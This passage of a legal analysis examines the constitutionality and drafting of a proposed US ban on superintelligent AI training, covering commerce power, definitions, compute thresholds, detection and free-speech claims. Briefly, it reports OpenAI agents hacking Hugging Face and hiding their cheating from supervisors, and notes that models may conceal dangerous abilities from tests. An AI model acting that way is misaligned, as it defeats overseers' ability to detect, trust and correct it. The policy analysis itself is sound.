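Congress could also attach a ban to a system of outside checks on AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office, the bill would define frontier developers, critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations in its part on frontier AI governance. Rules of that kind would show that Congress was regulating a national industry. They would support a ban less strongly than licences do, because the government would have to explain why outside checks on some models could not work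 unless others were banned.

### Banning a product for safety reasons

The Supreme Court has long treated a ban as a form of regulation. It upheld a ban on carrying lottery tickets between states in *Champion v. Ames* (1903), and in *Raich* it let Congress try to eliminate the marijuana market. Some originalists argue that to "regulate" trade originally meant to make it regular, not to stop it. Even if they are right, courts would have to abandon more than a century of decisions to apply that meaning to AI.

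Opponents could cite more public evidence for the claim that the sponsors care about survival and not trade. The Los Angeles Times quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill because he thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity." But Roll Call reports that Sanders also said AI could threaten the global financial system.

Under current law this motive does not matter much. Congress banned racial discrimination in hotels because it was unjust. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), the Supreme Court upheld the ban under the commerce power because discrimination made it harder for Black Americans to travel. The Court said the law's moral purpose did not make it less valid. Congress also bans heroin to protect health, not to help any industry.

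Safety can be the reason for a training ban, but a lawyer defending the ban should begin with the market for advanced models and then explain that Congress decided to keep one dangerous product out of that market.

### Four training runs

The legal argument becomes weaker as a training run moves further from a sale.

Suppose a company in Texas trains a model in its own data centre and sells cloud access to customers in every state. The weights never leave Texas, but the customers' requests and the model's answers cross state lines. *Darby* fits this case best, because it let Congress regulate production at a Georgia sawmill that made lumber for interstate sale.

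The company could argue that Congress should ban only the sale, not the training. *Darby* is a precedent against this argument too, because the Court let Congress control conditions at the mill in order to make a ban on shipment effective. The company would probably need the Supreme Court to restore the old distinction between manufacture and commerce.

A company might train a model for its customers and then keep it off the market because it did poorly in safety tests.

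*Wickard* is the closest precedent, because Filburn could have sold the wheat he kept. A company can likewise release a shelved model later, or use it to write software it would otherwise pay someone else to write. A rule based on the company's plans would also be hard to apply, since those plans can change after training. The Supreme Court recognized this difficulty in *Kidd*, but treated it as a reason to deny federal power.

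The company has a better argument if it never meant to sell the model and never releases the weights. It could then argue that it has added nothing to supply and that a ban on release would be enough. Congress has sometimes limited a ban in a similar way. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 forbids people to manufacture a banned hazardous product for sale, but not to make one for themselves. But a company that trains a model to improve its business is still acting for gain, so the training run would probably count as economic even under Barnett's stricter test.

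A university might train a large model to study how such systems work, publish a paper and never let anyone outside the laboratory use the weights. *Raich* is the closest precedent, particularly its treatment of Angel Raich's caregivers, who grew marijuana for her without charge. The university's nonprofit status would not settle the matter, because the Supreme Court also held in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997) that a nonprofit summer camp was engaged in commerce.

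However, the camp had paying customers from other states, and the laboratory has none. The university could add that the drug law separates research from trade by letting approved scientists work with Schedule I drugs. If Congress can allow research on heroin without losing control of the market, it may not need to imprison AI researchers who keep their models secure. The government would reply that weights are much easier to steal than heroin. That argument would probably be enough under rational-basis review, but it might fail if *McNutt* leads the Court to require real evidence that a ban is necessary.

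Besides prosecuting, the government might restrict training at universities through grant conditions. Most research universities take federal grants, and under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) Congress can attach related conditions to its money. It could refuse research funds to a university that trained prohibited models. A university could give up the money and keep training them, so a grant condition would be weaker than a ban, but Congress's power to impose it would not depend on whether research is commerce.

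A hobbyist with eight H100 chips at home would need about a century to perform 10^25 operations, so the pause would not affect him. He could download a model and train it further, which takes far less computation. If a ban covered that training, the second *Stewart* decision would be the closest precedent, because Stewart built his machine guns at home and kept them.

A hobbyist would argue that if the government can forbid training a model at home, it can forbid almost anything people do there. According to KSAT, John Ream's lawyers make the same argument about distilling, with cooking, gardening and remote work as their examples. The comparison is fair for most hobby projects. It is less fair for a model that could do serious harm, because a hobbyist can post the weights online for people across the country to download, and home cooking has no comparable reach.

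Someone who trained a model at home would have a stronger defence if equally capable models were already free to download. Their model would then add almost nothing to the supply, and stopping them would do little to protect any regulation of the market. Congress could answer that it is entitled to consider the combined effect of all home training, but it would need a reason to think that effect was significant.

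### A bare ban and a fuller statute

A ban with no findings, licensing or jurisdictional element would probably still be valid as applied to the commercial run and the cancelled release, because both are economic activity under *Raich*. Those three features matter mainly for the university and the hobbyist.

Licensing would help the government most. It would let prosecutors use Scalia's reasoning in Gonzales v. Raich, under which Congress could ban a training run that is not itself economic activity if the ban makes its regulation of the market effective. The government's argument would be strongest if the licensing system controlled who may train advanced models, how they must guard the weights and who may buy access, and if it took effect soon after the ban.

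Findings would be most useful if they included the kind of evidence O'Connor found missing from the drug law. Congress could record how much companies spend on training, how often they use their own models instead of buying them, and how often outsiders have stolen or leaked weights. It could also explain why inspectors would struggle to stop a dangerous model once it has been trained.

Findings about catastrophe alone would do less to defend a training ban than findings that connect training to commerce. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences, which explains why Congress might want to act but does not connect the activity to commerce. The omission matters less in that bill because building a data centre is plainly economic.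 In a ban on all advanced training, the government could lose the university's case because of it.

Whether a jurisdictional element helps could depend on its wording. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an arson law covering buildings "used in" interstate commerce did not apply to an ordinary private home, even though the home had a mortgage and insurance from other states. A training ban with those words might not cover a university model that nobody outside the laboratory used.

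The phrase "affects interstate commerce" covers more. In *Taylor v. United States* (2016), the Court held that similar words in the federal robbery law covered an attempt to rob a marijuana dealer of his drugs, even if the drugs were local, because *Raich* had already established that Congress could regulate the marijuana market as a whole. Prosecutors could try to apply the same reasoning to a university's model, but a court would first have to accept that Congress may regulate all advanced training.

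Congress could also list several alternative links to interstate or foreign commerce, as it did for nuclear weapons. One could be that a training run used data, software or equipment from another state. The federal law against producing sexual images of children already has a similar element. In *United States v. Jeronimo-Bautista* (2005), the Tenth Circuit relied on *Raich* to allow the prosecution of a man who had used a foreign-made camera to make such images in Utah, although there was no evidence that he had sold or shared them. The case closely parallels training a model that is never sold, since the product was information that stayed with its maker. But Congress was trying to close down an established illegal market, and a challenger would argue that no such market exists for superintelligence.

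An element based on equipment would cover nearly every training run, so it would do little to answer Kozinski's complaint that such rules have no limit. An element requiring intent to sell would set a real limit but exempt the laboratories Congress might most want to reach. The better choice is probably to include both the equipment and the effect on commerce, and to justify the breadth with findings and licensing.

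The sponsors will soon have a chance to make these changes. The bill is in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a new version would have better prospects in committee, but overriding a presidential veto would still take two-thirds of each chamber.

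A new version of the ban could put training for commercial use and all other training in separate sections, with a clause saying that each should stand if a court strikes down the other. A university could then win its case without freeing companies from the ban.

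## How a ban defines the thing it bans

Whichever power Congress relies on, a ban on AI training must make clear which models it covers. Congress defined machine guns by how they fire, drugs by their chemistry and fissile material by its isotopes. Police can seize any of these and have a laboratory test it. Congress could define prohibited AI models by what they can do or by how much computation was used to train them. But a developer may not know what a model can do until training is over, and the amount of computation becomes a less reliable measure of danger every year.

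### Machine guns and bump stocks

Section 922(o) uses the definition of a machine gun in 26 U.S.C. 5845(b), which covers any weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot or "can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger." The definition also covers parts, such as a Glock switch, meant for converting other guns into machine guns. An examiner can usually tell whether a gun meets the definition by inspecting and firing it.

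*Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a Supreme Court case, concerned bump stocks, which let a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's finger and fire almost as fast as some machine guns. The ATF had advised more than ten times that rifles with these devices were not machine guns. It reversed its position in a 2018 rule, after a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in October 2017. Michael Cargill handed in two bump stocks and sued.

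He won by six votes to three. Thomas wrote for the majority that the trigger resets before every shot, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger. Thomas also wrote that the rifle does not fire automatically, because the shooter must keep pushing it forward with his other hand. The government warned that this reading would let people evade the ban. Thomas answered that the statute was far from useless even if it did not cover bump stocks.

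Courts will probably apply a technical definition exactly as written, even when a product just outside it is about as dangerous. If Congress banned training runs of 10^25 operations or more, a developer could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and have nearly the same model. Congress can amend a definition that proves too narrow, but bills to ban bump stocks have stalled since 2017.

### Drugs and near copies

The Controlled Substances Act lists most drugs by chemical name, so a laboratory can identify them from a small sample. Underground chemists responded by altering the molecules slightly. The Analogue Act of 1986 treats a new substance as a Schedule I drug if people are meant to consume it and it is substantially similar to a Schedule I or II drug. Most courts read the Act to require similarity in both chemical structure and actual or intended effect.

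Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts," which are synthetic stimulants, to a video shop in Virginia in packets marked "not for human consumption." In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove both that he meant people to take them and that he knew either that federal law controlled the substance or what features made it an analogue. McFadden also argued that the law's test for an analogue, "substantially similar," was too vague. The Court replied that requiring proof of knowledge reduces that problem.

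Congress could ban AI models "substantially similar" to prohibited ones, as it does with drugs. But a chemist can compare an analogue with a listed drug whose structure and effects are known, and nobody has built a superintelligence to compare a model with.

### Isotopes and quantities

Special nuclear material includes plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and a laboratory can measure whether a sample contains more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its toughest security rules to anyone holding at least five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or two kilograms of plutonium.

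Limits like these can stay in force for decades. The amount of plutonium needed for a chain reaction depends on physics, and better engineering reduces it only so far.

### Defining a model by what it can do

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. On September 3, Sanders and Casar proposed to cover a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 release, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains." A system that merely equals people at most tasks would no longer qualify. Neither version specifies whether to compare the system with average people or experts, or how to count domains.

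The bill's ban on precursors covers much more than superintelligence itself. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

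Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, because the sponsors said in their release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI." It also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

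This reading is plausible, but a court could decide that a model automates the process of research only if it can do the whole process without people. The sponsors' press release would not bind the court. The wording may soon matter more, because Casar said in November that he wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly designing and building better AI). The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

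A gunsmith knows when he is building a machine gun, and a chemist usually knows which molecule he is trying to make. A developer starting a training run knows less about what the model will be able to do. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI predicted the model's average error from much smaller runs, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. Users can also discover new abilities after training, for instance by giving a model better tools.

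Tests may miss a dangerous ability if a model conceals it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. Congress could still require developers to test a model at set points during training and stop if it passed a stated limit. Developers could follow that rule without predicting what the finished model could do, though a dangerous ability might appear between tests.

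### Vagueness and intent

Under the Due Process Clause, a criminal law is void if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids or is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The leading recent case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson, a felon who had possessed guns, faced at least 15 years in prison because the government said he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

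The statute named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any crime whose conduct "presents a serious potential risk" of injury. Justice Scalia's majority opinion struck down the added clause because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that risk was serious enough, with only four dissimilar examples to guide them.

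The bill's precursor definition also combines a list of examples with a loose phrase, "could lead to." If prosecutors could add traits to the list, a developer would have to guess which abilities might produce something nobody has built. The definition would be much safer if it covered only the six listed traits. Scalia wrote in *Johnson* that a law may generally require juries to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. Under the bill, a jury would consider the developer's actual model, so the bill is easier to defend than the clause in *Johnson*.

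A law is not vague just because a training run's result is hard to predict. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court distinguished a law that leaves unclear which fact the government must prove from one that makes the fact clear but hard to prove. A ban on models that exceed a stated score on a named test would be clear even if no developer could be sure of the score in advance, though that uncertainty would raise a question of intent.

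Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, but he said it had never done so while he had it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. The bill sets a lower standard, recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This standard suits an uncertain technology because it covers a developer who sees warning signs and carries on. But experts disagree about how close superintelligence is, so a developer could honestly claim they thought the risk was small.

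Congress could instead ban training intended to create superintelligence. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, points out that companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have publicly said they are building it. Prosecutors could use those statements as evidence, but companies would probably stop making them, much as McFadden's packets carried a label saying they were not for human use. An intent requirement would also exempt a developer who created superintelligence by accident.

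### Compute thresholds in current law

A compute threshold avoids most of these problems. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and an auditor can check that number against chip records.

KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* describes regulators' early use of 10^26 operations as a warning line. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above that level, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning towards it. New York's RAISE Act will also use it when the act takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws impose safety and reporting duties but do not prohibit training. Congress does not appear to have enacted a comparable threshold.

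Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the new department's secretary would adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would also forbid modifying or fine-tuning covered systems. Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded copy of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model at home could therefore break the law while using far fewer than 10^25 operations.

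Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give officials less power over the definition. The bill would require government testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

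Letting a secretary change the threshold would probably be constitutional if Congress gave clear criteria. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the attorney general's power to add drugs to Schedule I temporarily, although each addition made new conduct a crime. An annual review may be necessary, since Congress would struggle to pass a new law as often as the technology changes.

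Counting the computation used to train a model can still mislead, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a method called distillation. The small model benefits from the computation used to train the larger one, but its total omits that computation unless the law counts both training runs.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) compared models across many tests and estimated that the computation needed falls roughly sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were nearer threefold, which the paper described as broadly consistent with its own because all such estimates are very uncertain.

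Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations today to produce a model with some dangerous ability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the requirement after three years falls to 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it falls to 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23. Both figures are below the bill's starting threshold of 10^25. The table converts both figures into H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, at $2 to $3 an hour.

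| | Operations | Chip hours | Chip rental | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 69 million | $140–210 million | About 8 years |
| After three years, at threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.6 million | $5–8 million | 107 days |
| After three years, at sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^23 | 320,000 | $0.6–1 million | 13 days |

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), estimated that the required computation halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That wide interval corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction each year. After three years, the requirement could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25.

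Leahy and Alfour give an example from the engineer Andrej Karpathy, who put the cost of training GPT-2, a 2019 model, at about $43,000 originally and $73 today. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years, although some of the saving came from better and cheaper chips.

These averages may overstate the benefit to small developers. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at large scale, so efficiency improved far more slowly for small models.

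The secretary could keep lowering the threshold, but that would cover many more people. Universities and small nonprofit laboratories can afford a $1 million run, and their unsold models are the hardest for Congress to regulate under the Commerce Clause. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do.

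### Controls on what makers need

When a finished product is hard to find, Congress often regulates what people need to make it. Since 1988 federal law has controlled the main chemicals used to produce illegal drugs. Many of these chemicals have ordinary uses, so possessing one is a serious crime only if the person intends to make an illegal drug with it or has reason to believe that someone will.

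In 2006 Congress required shops to keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, behind the counter and limited each buyer to 3.6 grams of the ingredient a day. Police found fewer home laboratories at first. Makers then switched to smaller batches and sent groups of people to buy from many shops, while producers in Mexico supplied more of the market.

Congress controls a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Some companies sold kits with unfinished frames without background checks, arguing that the kits were not firearms. Buyers could then assemble untraceable guns at home. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule covering some of these kits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule against a facial challenge in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), by seven votes to two.

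Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on the Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm, which includes a weapon that someone can "readily" convert to fire. He described a person building a working pistol in 21 minutes from a kit they had never seen before. He did not decide how unfinished a kit must be to fall outside the law.

The government won *VanDerStok* and lost *Cargill* largely because of the words Congress chose. A drafter who wants to cover a model that needs only a little more training should say so in the definition. The September 3 summary did this by referring to systems that someone could easily modify, but the later release leaves out that reference.

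The Atomic Energy Act calls mined uranium and thorium "source material". Its licensing rules exempt mixtures containing less than 0.05% of these metals by weight. Few ordinary businesses handle enough of either to need a licence.

Advanced AI chips are the most obvious input for Congress to control. A few companies design most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading ones. Since October 2022, federal export rules have restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China and some other countries. A company in the United States needs no federal licence to buy these chips for use in the country, though Congress could require one.

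Congress could limit the burden by regulating only large clusters. A Senate bill in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025) defined a covered data centre as machines in one place with a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100 chips have that capacity, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

Leahy and Alfour support banning superintelligence but oppose a domestic ban on new data centres, because the same hardware is valuable for science, business and defence. They also argue that under a construction ban, companies could still train stronger models in existing centres as methods improve, and could build new centres abroad. These are good objections to a ban on building, but they are weaker against licences that cover existing chips and restrict only what owners may train on them. Officials enforcing such licences would have to check how the chips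 were being used.

### Detecting a prohibited run

Investigators can find a training run while it is happening or find the weights afterwards, but neither is much like finding drugs. An outside observer cannot reliably tell from a cluster's electricity use alone whether it is training a model or doing other work. Training often produces steadier power use and heavier traffic between chips, but a developer who knew inspectors were looking for these signs could disguise some of them.

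An inspector can count a model's parameters from its weights but cannot tell how much data the developer used, and so cannot calculate the training compute. Investigators would need chip logs, purchase records or witnesses. If the ban defined models by capability, investigators could test a seized model directly, but they would face the same difficulty as developers in proving what it could do.

Model weights are also harder to confiscate than plutonium because they can be copied. Seizing one copy leaves any others usable. If a court ordered a developer to delete a model, it could not easily confirm that no copies were left.

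Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to monitor training itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, and developers would keep records of their training data and methods. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training run to see whether the snapshots matched the records. The method would require changes to chips and a reliable register of who owns them. Older chips without the feature would escape this monitoring for years.

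Officials may look at a large industrial site fairly freely. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency did not conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when it photographed a chemical plant from the air. Homes have stronger protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to use a thermal camera to detect heat from marijuana lamps in a house. The same rule would apply to agents measuring heat from a hobbyist's chips at home.

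### How long large runs will stay visible

A supporter of a ban can reply that officials do not need to watch homes or small offices, because training the most advanced models requires enormous facilities. With cooling and other equipment, the 100,000 H100 chips needed to complete 10^26 operations in a month would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The developer would need planning permission, a large grid connection and many contractors, and satellites could photograph the buildings. The government could probably find every such site in the United States today.

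This is much less true of a model that is only as capable as today's best. After three years at the threefold rate, 1,000 chips could produce one in 107 days. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial data centre alongside other customers' machines. At the sixfold rate, 100 chips could do it in about four and a half months, drawing roughly 140 kilowatts, which is less than many large supermarkets use. Newer chips would shrink the site further.

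A developer could also divide the work among several places. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of 10^26. Slow internet connections make much larger runs difficult but not impossible.

The reply is more convincing for superintelligence itself. If the first such system needs far more computation than current models, its developer will need a large, visible facility, and officials could stop the run before anyone had weights to copy. A ban might also slow improvements in training methods, since researchers often need large experiments to learn which ideas work. But nobody knows how much computation superintelligence requires, and the amount will probably fall during a ban. Inspecting only the largest sites may work for several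 years, perhaps longer, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

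## Speech and property claims against a training ban

Even if Congress has the power to ban AI training and defines the banned models clearly, the ban could still violate an individual right. Challengers to the earlier bans claimed different rights. Machine-gun owners have relied on the Second Amendment, distillers argued that wartime prohibition took their property, and a magazine challenged the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules as censorship.

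Such a claim can succeed even when nobody disputes Congress's power. A small American branch of a Brazilian church drinks a sacramental tea containing DMT, a Schedule I drug. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a year after *Raich*, the government argued that it could not make an exception to the drug laws for the church. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government, relying on a 1993 statute that requires the government to justify each substantial burden on religious practice. AI developers would more likely claim freedom of speech, or compensation for lost property.

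### The argument that training is speech

In the 1990s, federal rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was expression and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never ruled, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

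In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that courts should also consider what the code does when someone runs it. The Second Circuit relied on this distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The court upheld an order against him because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information a reader could get from its code.

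These cases protect training software better than they protect model weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are closer to instructions for a machine. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the same distinction. A training ban could forbid only running the algorithms at a large scale, leaving everyone free to publish and teach them.

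The question became practical in June 2026, when the Trump administration put export controls on two newly released Anthropic models and the company shut off access to both, according to Masnick (2026).

A developer might also compare training to reading. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it also said that creating information is speech, and struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products to doctors. A training run likewise extracts patterns from text, much of which anyone may lawfully read. But nobody reads anything during the run, and a ban would still let the developer's staff read the same text or analyse it with smaller models.

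Developers have a better claim based on what models produce. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that people have a right to encounter ideas whatever their source, and that companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's objectives. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) makes a similar claim about training data and fine-tuning in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*.

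Congress could not avoid a speech claim just by acting before a model produces anything, because a law can restrict speech by restricting what people need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used.

### The argument that training is conduct

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a 2024 California bill that would have required safety precautions for large models. It argues that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. It also says that a chatbot's answers do not express its developer's views, since the developer may know nothing about the subject and may disagree with the answer.

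Part of this argument relies on an old test that asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* points out that the Supreme Court later rejected a strict version of that test because it would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings from First Amendment protection. Another Lawfare article goes further, arguing that language models are "pure speech" because they are made from expression and model it. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

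The defence of a training ban is stronger if it focuses on Congress's reasons for acting. A ban based on compute would apply equally to a model that writes essays and one that designs proteins. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped book sales, but the state was not objecting to the books or to anything else expressive.

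FIRE distinguishes AI agents that are engaged in speech from those that are not by the job a person has given them, rather than by how independently they work. An agent that spends days persuading a senator is engaged in speech, while one that drives a car to Philadelphia is not, even though it exchanges messages with maps and sensors on the way. The computer break-ins that the bill's sponsors cite are much more like driving than persuading.

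### The *O'Brien* test

If a court decided that training is partly expressive, it would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, not for his message. Under the test, the government may restrict partly expressive conduct if it has the constitutional power to do so, the law furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

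Congress must have constitutional power to enact the ban, which again raises the question of whether the Commerce Clause covers a university's unsold model. If neither that clause nor another power allows Congress to regulate the model, the university wins without needing a speech argument.

Preventing mass death or attacks on computer networks is an important interest. However, under *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the government must show that the danger is real, and nobody has built superintelligence. The Supreme Court was fairly lenient about predictions in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, fearing that China could collect data on the app's 170 million American users. TikTok called the danger speculative, but the Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that legislators must often act before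 they have complete evidence. A ban's defenders could also cite past events, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Most of the dangers that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act addresses have little to do with expression. Its precursor list is more vulnerable to a speech challenge because it covers the ability to deceive people and to help design weapons, both of which a chatbot does with words. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a stricter test than *O'Brien* because a law against supporting terrorist groups applied to people who wanted to give those groups legal and political advice. The Court still upheld the law, largely because of the national security interest. Congress would reduce the legal risk if it banned models that can carry out attacks or escape control, and treated dangerous instructions separately.

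The sponsors' speeches would probably not make the law look like censorship. In *O'Brien* the Court said it would not strike down an otherwise valid law just because some members of Congress had wanted to silence protesters, and Sanders and Casar have not said they want to silence anyone.

The last condition affects the two parts of the bill differently. The permanent ban leaves people free to train and use less capable models for almost any kind of expression. The pause would stop the training of every model above 10^25 operations, including ones that do little except write and translate. *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) requires the government to show that it seriously considered milder measures, though it need not choose the least restrictive law. The government could answer that it needs a short pause to write rules because it cannot yet tell which models are dangerous. That answer becomes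 less convincing each year the department has no staff. Lawfare's defence of the California bill accepts that a state could not set safety standards so high that nobody could meet them.

*TikTok* does not fully answer this objection. The Court only assumed that the First Amendment applied, and it called its decision narrow. It also noted that the app could keep operating under a new owner, whereas a developer could not escape the training ban by selling its company.

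### Licences to train and release models

A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. If weights or outputs count as speech, courts could strike down that requirement even where they would uphold a flat ban on dangerous training.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that approves films before cinemas can show them must decide quickly, go to court itself if it wants to stop a film, and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow an approval system for AI models that had enough safeguards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that Congress should include these safeguards even though nobody knows whether weights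 are speech. They would place little burden on the government. The sponsors' summaries give no deadline for the department's decisions, so adding one would be an easy improvement.

### What courts have said about AI output

None of the 2025 or 2026 rulings discussed here decides whether Congress may ban training. The closest ones concern what AI systems produce, and trial courts have disagreed.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech (FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, where Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI decides for itself what is hateful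 (quoted in Mintz 2025). But Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). A Georgia state court suggested that such output could be expressive (Davis+Gilbert, *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*).

The reasoning in a later case helps the government more. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila declined to block a California law restricting addictive social media feeds for children. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he saw the feeds as a mirror of each user's interests, not as the platforms' own speech. A developer could argue that its case is different, because a feed mostly passes on what other people wrote, while a language model composes new text and its developer works hard to shape how the model answers.

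Salib, a law professor, argues that AI output is not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating, but that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to tools people use to speak and listen. This is probably the most persuasive view for training. It would lead a court to something like the *O'Brien* test without requiring it to decide that a chatbot is a speaker.

More decisions are likely soon. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. In one, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

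### The *Progressive* case

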